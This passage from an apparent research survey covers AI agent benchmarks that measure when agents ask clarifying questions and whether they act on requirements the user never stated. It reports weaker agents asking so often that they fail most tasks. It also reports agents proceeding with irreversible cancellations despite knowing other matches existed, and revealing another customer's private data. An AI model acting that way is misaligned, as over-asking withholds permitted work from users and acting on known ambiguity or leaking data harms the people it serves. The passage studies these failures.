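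The low score for triggered preferences in shopping is based on few cases, because only about one scenario in three included such a preference. It still points to a problem that more questions won't solve. Asking "Is there anything else you want?" doesn't help, because the simulated user responds only if the agent mentions the particular feature. A real shopper might be more forthcoming, but people can't ask for a feature they have never heard of, so the agent has to show them what is available.

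### Asking too often and guessing wrongly

Suppose an agent's best guess has a probability q of being wrong, a wrong guess would cost the user L, and a question costs c in time and annoyance. If the user can answer reliably, asking is worthwhile when

q × L > c.

If an agent has a 5% chance of cancelling the wrong $400 flight, guessing costs $20 on average, so asking the user is worthwhile if the question takes a dollar's worth of their time. The same chance of choosing the wrong font, a mistake worth perhaps $2, costs only 10 cents on average and doesn't justify the question. The chance of a mistake is hard for the agent to estimate, because its estimate leaves out any requirement it hasn't thought of.

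Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave q out of their standard. The agent must ask if a search may have left out other reservations, however unlikely they are. The newest models mostly asked after a note that others might match, going ahead in just 4% to 13% of runs when only one reservation existed. Asking this often is safe for flights, but it would soon become tiresome if every search tool attached such a note.

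Telling an agent to be more careful can make it hesitate when it has no need to. *ACCORD* includes a prompt that makes the agent decide before every step whether to ask the user about an uncertainty. The Claude and GPT models hardly changed, while weaker models asked so many questions that they reached the conversation limit. Llama 3.1 70B completed 95.7% of the travel tasks without the prompt and 22.5% with it. Zhao and colleagues tried a line telling agents to ask whenever a description fits more than one record. It cut the earlier agents' average rate of acting despite a count of two matching records from 54% to 9%. But only seven of the 36 agents used it selectively, and 16 held back in at least three quarters of runs even when there was one record.

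A fair test therefore has to penalise both errors. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks in which one version is fine and the other has a single flaw, such as a missing parameter, contradictory instructions or a broken tool. An agent gets credit only if it acts on the first and refuses or asks on the second, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right.

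Agents also ask the wrong questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) gives phone agents a history of the user's behaviour, from which they can work out some missing details but not others. The best agent asked about just 44.3% of the details it could learn only by asking, and between 23% and 40% of the questions agents asked were unnecessary. On the information tasks of *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out and 53% concerned one the user had already stated. Even when agents asked about an omitted requirement on information tasks, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases. The simulated user may be part of the reason, since 78% of its answers added details that weren't part of the task.

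Training can improve an agent's judgement of when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask when the answer is worth the interruption. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84.0% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in that judgement, so the rate of asking is a poor measure of it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) suggests that a coding agent should search for test cases where two plausible readings of a requirement call for different behaviour, and ask about those. This resembles the information-gain rule for choosing comparisons.

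Looking things up can also expose private data. When the customer-service tool returned both customers with the same name, agents usually read both profiles, and in nearly a third of conversations they revealed some of the other customer's data. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits such lookups by first estimating how far the user's real need goes beyond the literal question. For example, someone who asks where Lin Wei is may want to know whether she is free to talk. A gap of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 allows the agent up to three lookups. On simple factual questions, the agent made 1.4 lookups on average and scored 0.70 for accuracy, while a program that consulted all eight tools every time scored 0.77. On a small set of privacy-sensitive questions, the agent never used a forbidden tool. The models were small and old, but the trade-off between limiting lookups and answering accurately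 will remain with better ones.

### Knowing about a requirement and acting on it

An agent that violates an unstated requirement may not have known about it, or may have known and proceeded anyway. If it didn't know, it needs better evidence or more investigation; if it did, the way it uses what it knows needs to change.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, used 1,000 questions to measure separately whether models recognize ambiguity and whether they ask about it. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has a different answer for each film version. Most models spotted 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. When they were simply given the questions, even the model that asked most often sought clarification only about 5% of the time. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous,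 so some of their correct judgments came from a habit of answering "ambiguous". A wrong guess about a film also does little harm, and the models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old.

The reservation tests give firmer evidence because the action was irreversible and the search result included the count. Most of the earlier agents could report the count when the researchers asked for it separately, but most of those agents still acted in at least a quarter of runs. Several models, including MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-20b, mentioned the count in their written reasoning in at least 85% of the runs where they acted.

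It also matters when an agent points out a problem. In their paired tasks, Liu and colleagues saw agents cancel a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Judged by its final message, such an agent recognised the problem, but the user no longer has a flight.

Success can be as misleading as failure. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent must work out which item a user means. In 69 of the 78 successful runs reviewed, at least two readings were still possible when the agent chose. The user had answered a question first in only three runs. The rest were mostly lucky or well-judged guesses, which a score for the final result can't be used to distinguish from understanding.

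The four main benchmarks differ in what they can reveal about the cause of a failure.

| Benchmark | What the agent can find out | What a failure can show |
|---|---|---|
| *Implicit Intelligence* | The requirement, by exploring; it can't ask | The log of actions shows whether the agent looked. The pass rate doesn't separate overlooking a clue from ignoring it. |
| *AM-Bench* | Little about a missing constraint | Mostly that the agent didn't know. With an ambiguous constraint, it may have misread the rule or ignored it. |
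| *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* | Exactly what the researchers let the search return | Acting on a hidden match shows ignorance; acting after reporting the count shows knowledge that didn't change behaviour. |
| *ACCORD* | Whatever the simulated user reveals | The conversation shows whether the agent drew the preference out. The score alone doesn't show whether it then forgot it. |

An agent can also know a detail only partly. From a count, it can learn that a second reservation exists, but nothing else about it. Earlier agents rarely acted after opening the second reservation, but they acted in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't open it. Since the agents chose whether to open it, this doesn't prove that opening it made them careful. An experiment with one model, gpt-oss-120b, provides stronger evidence. When Zhao and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from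 low to high, it opened the second reservation in 95% of runs instead of 8%, and its rate of acting despite the count fell from 95% to 3%. When there was only one matching reservation, it still acted 96% of the time.
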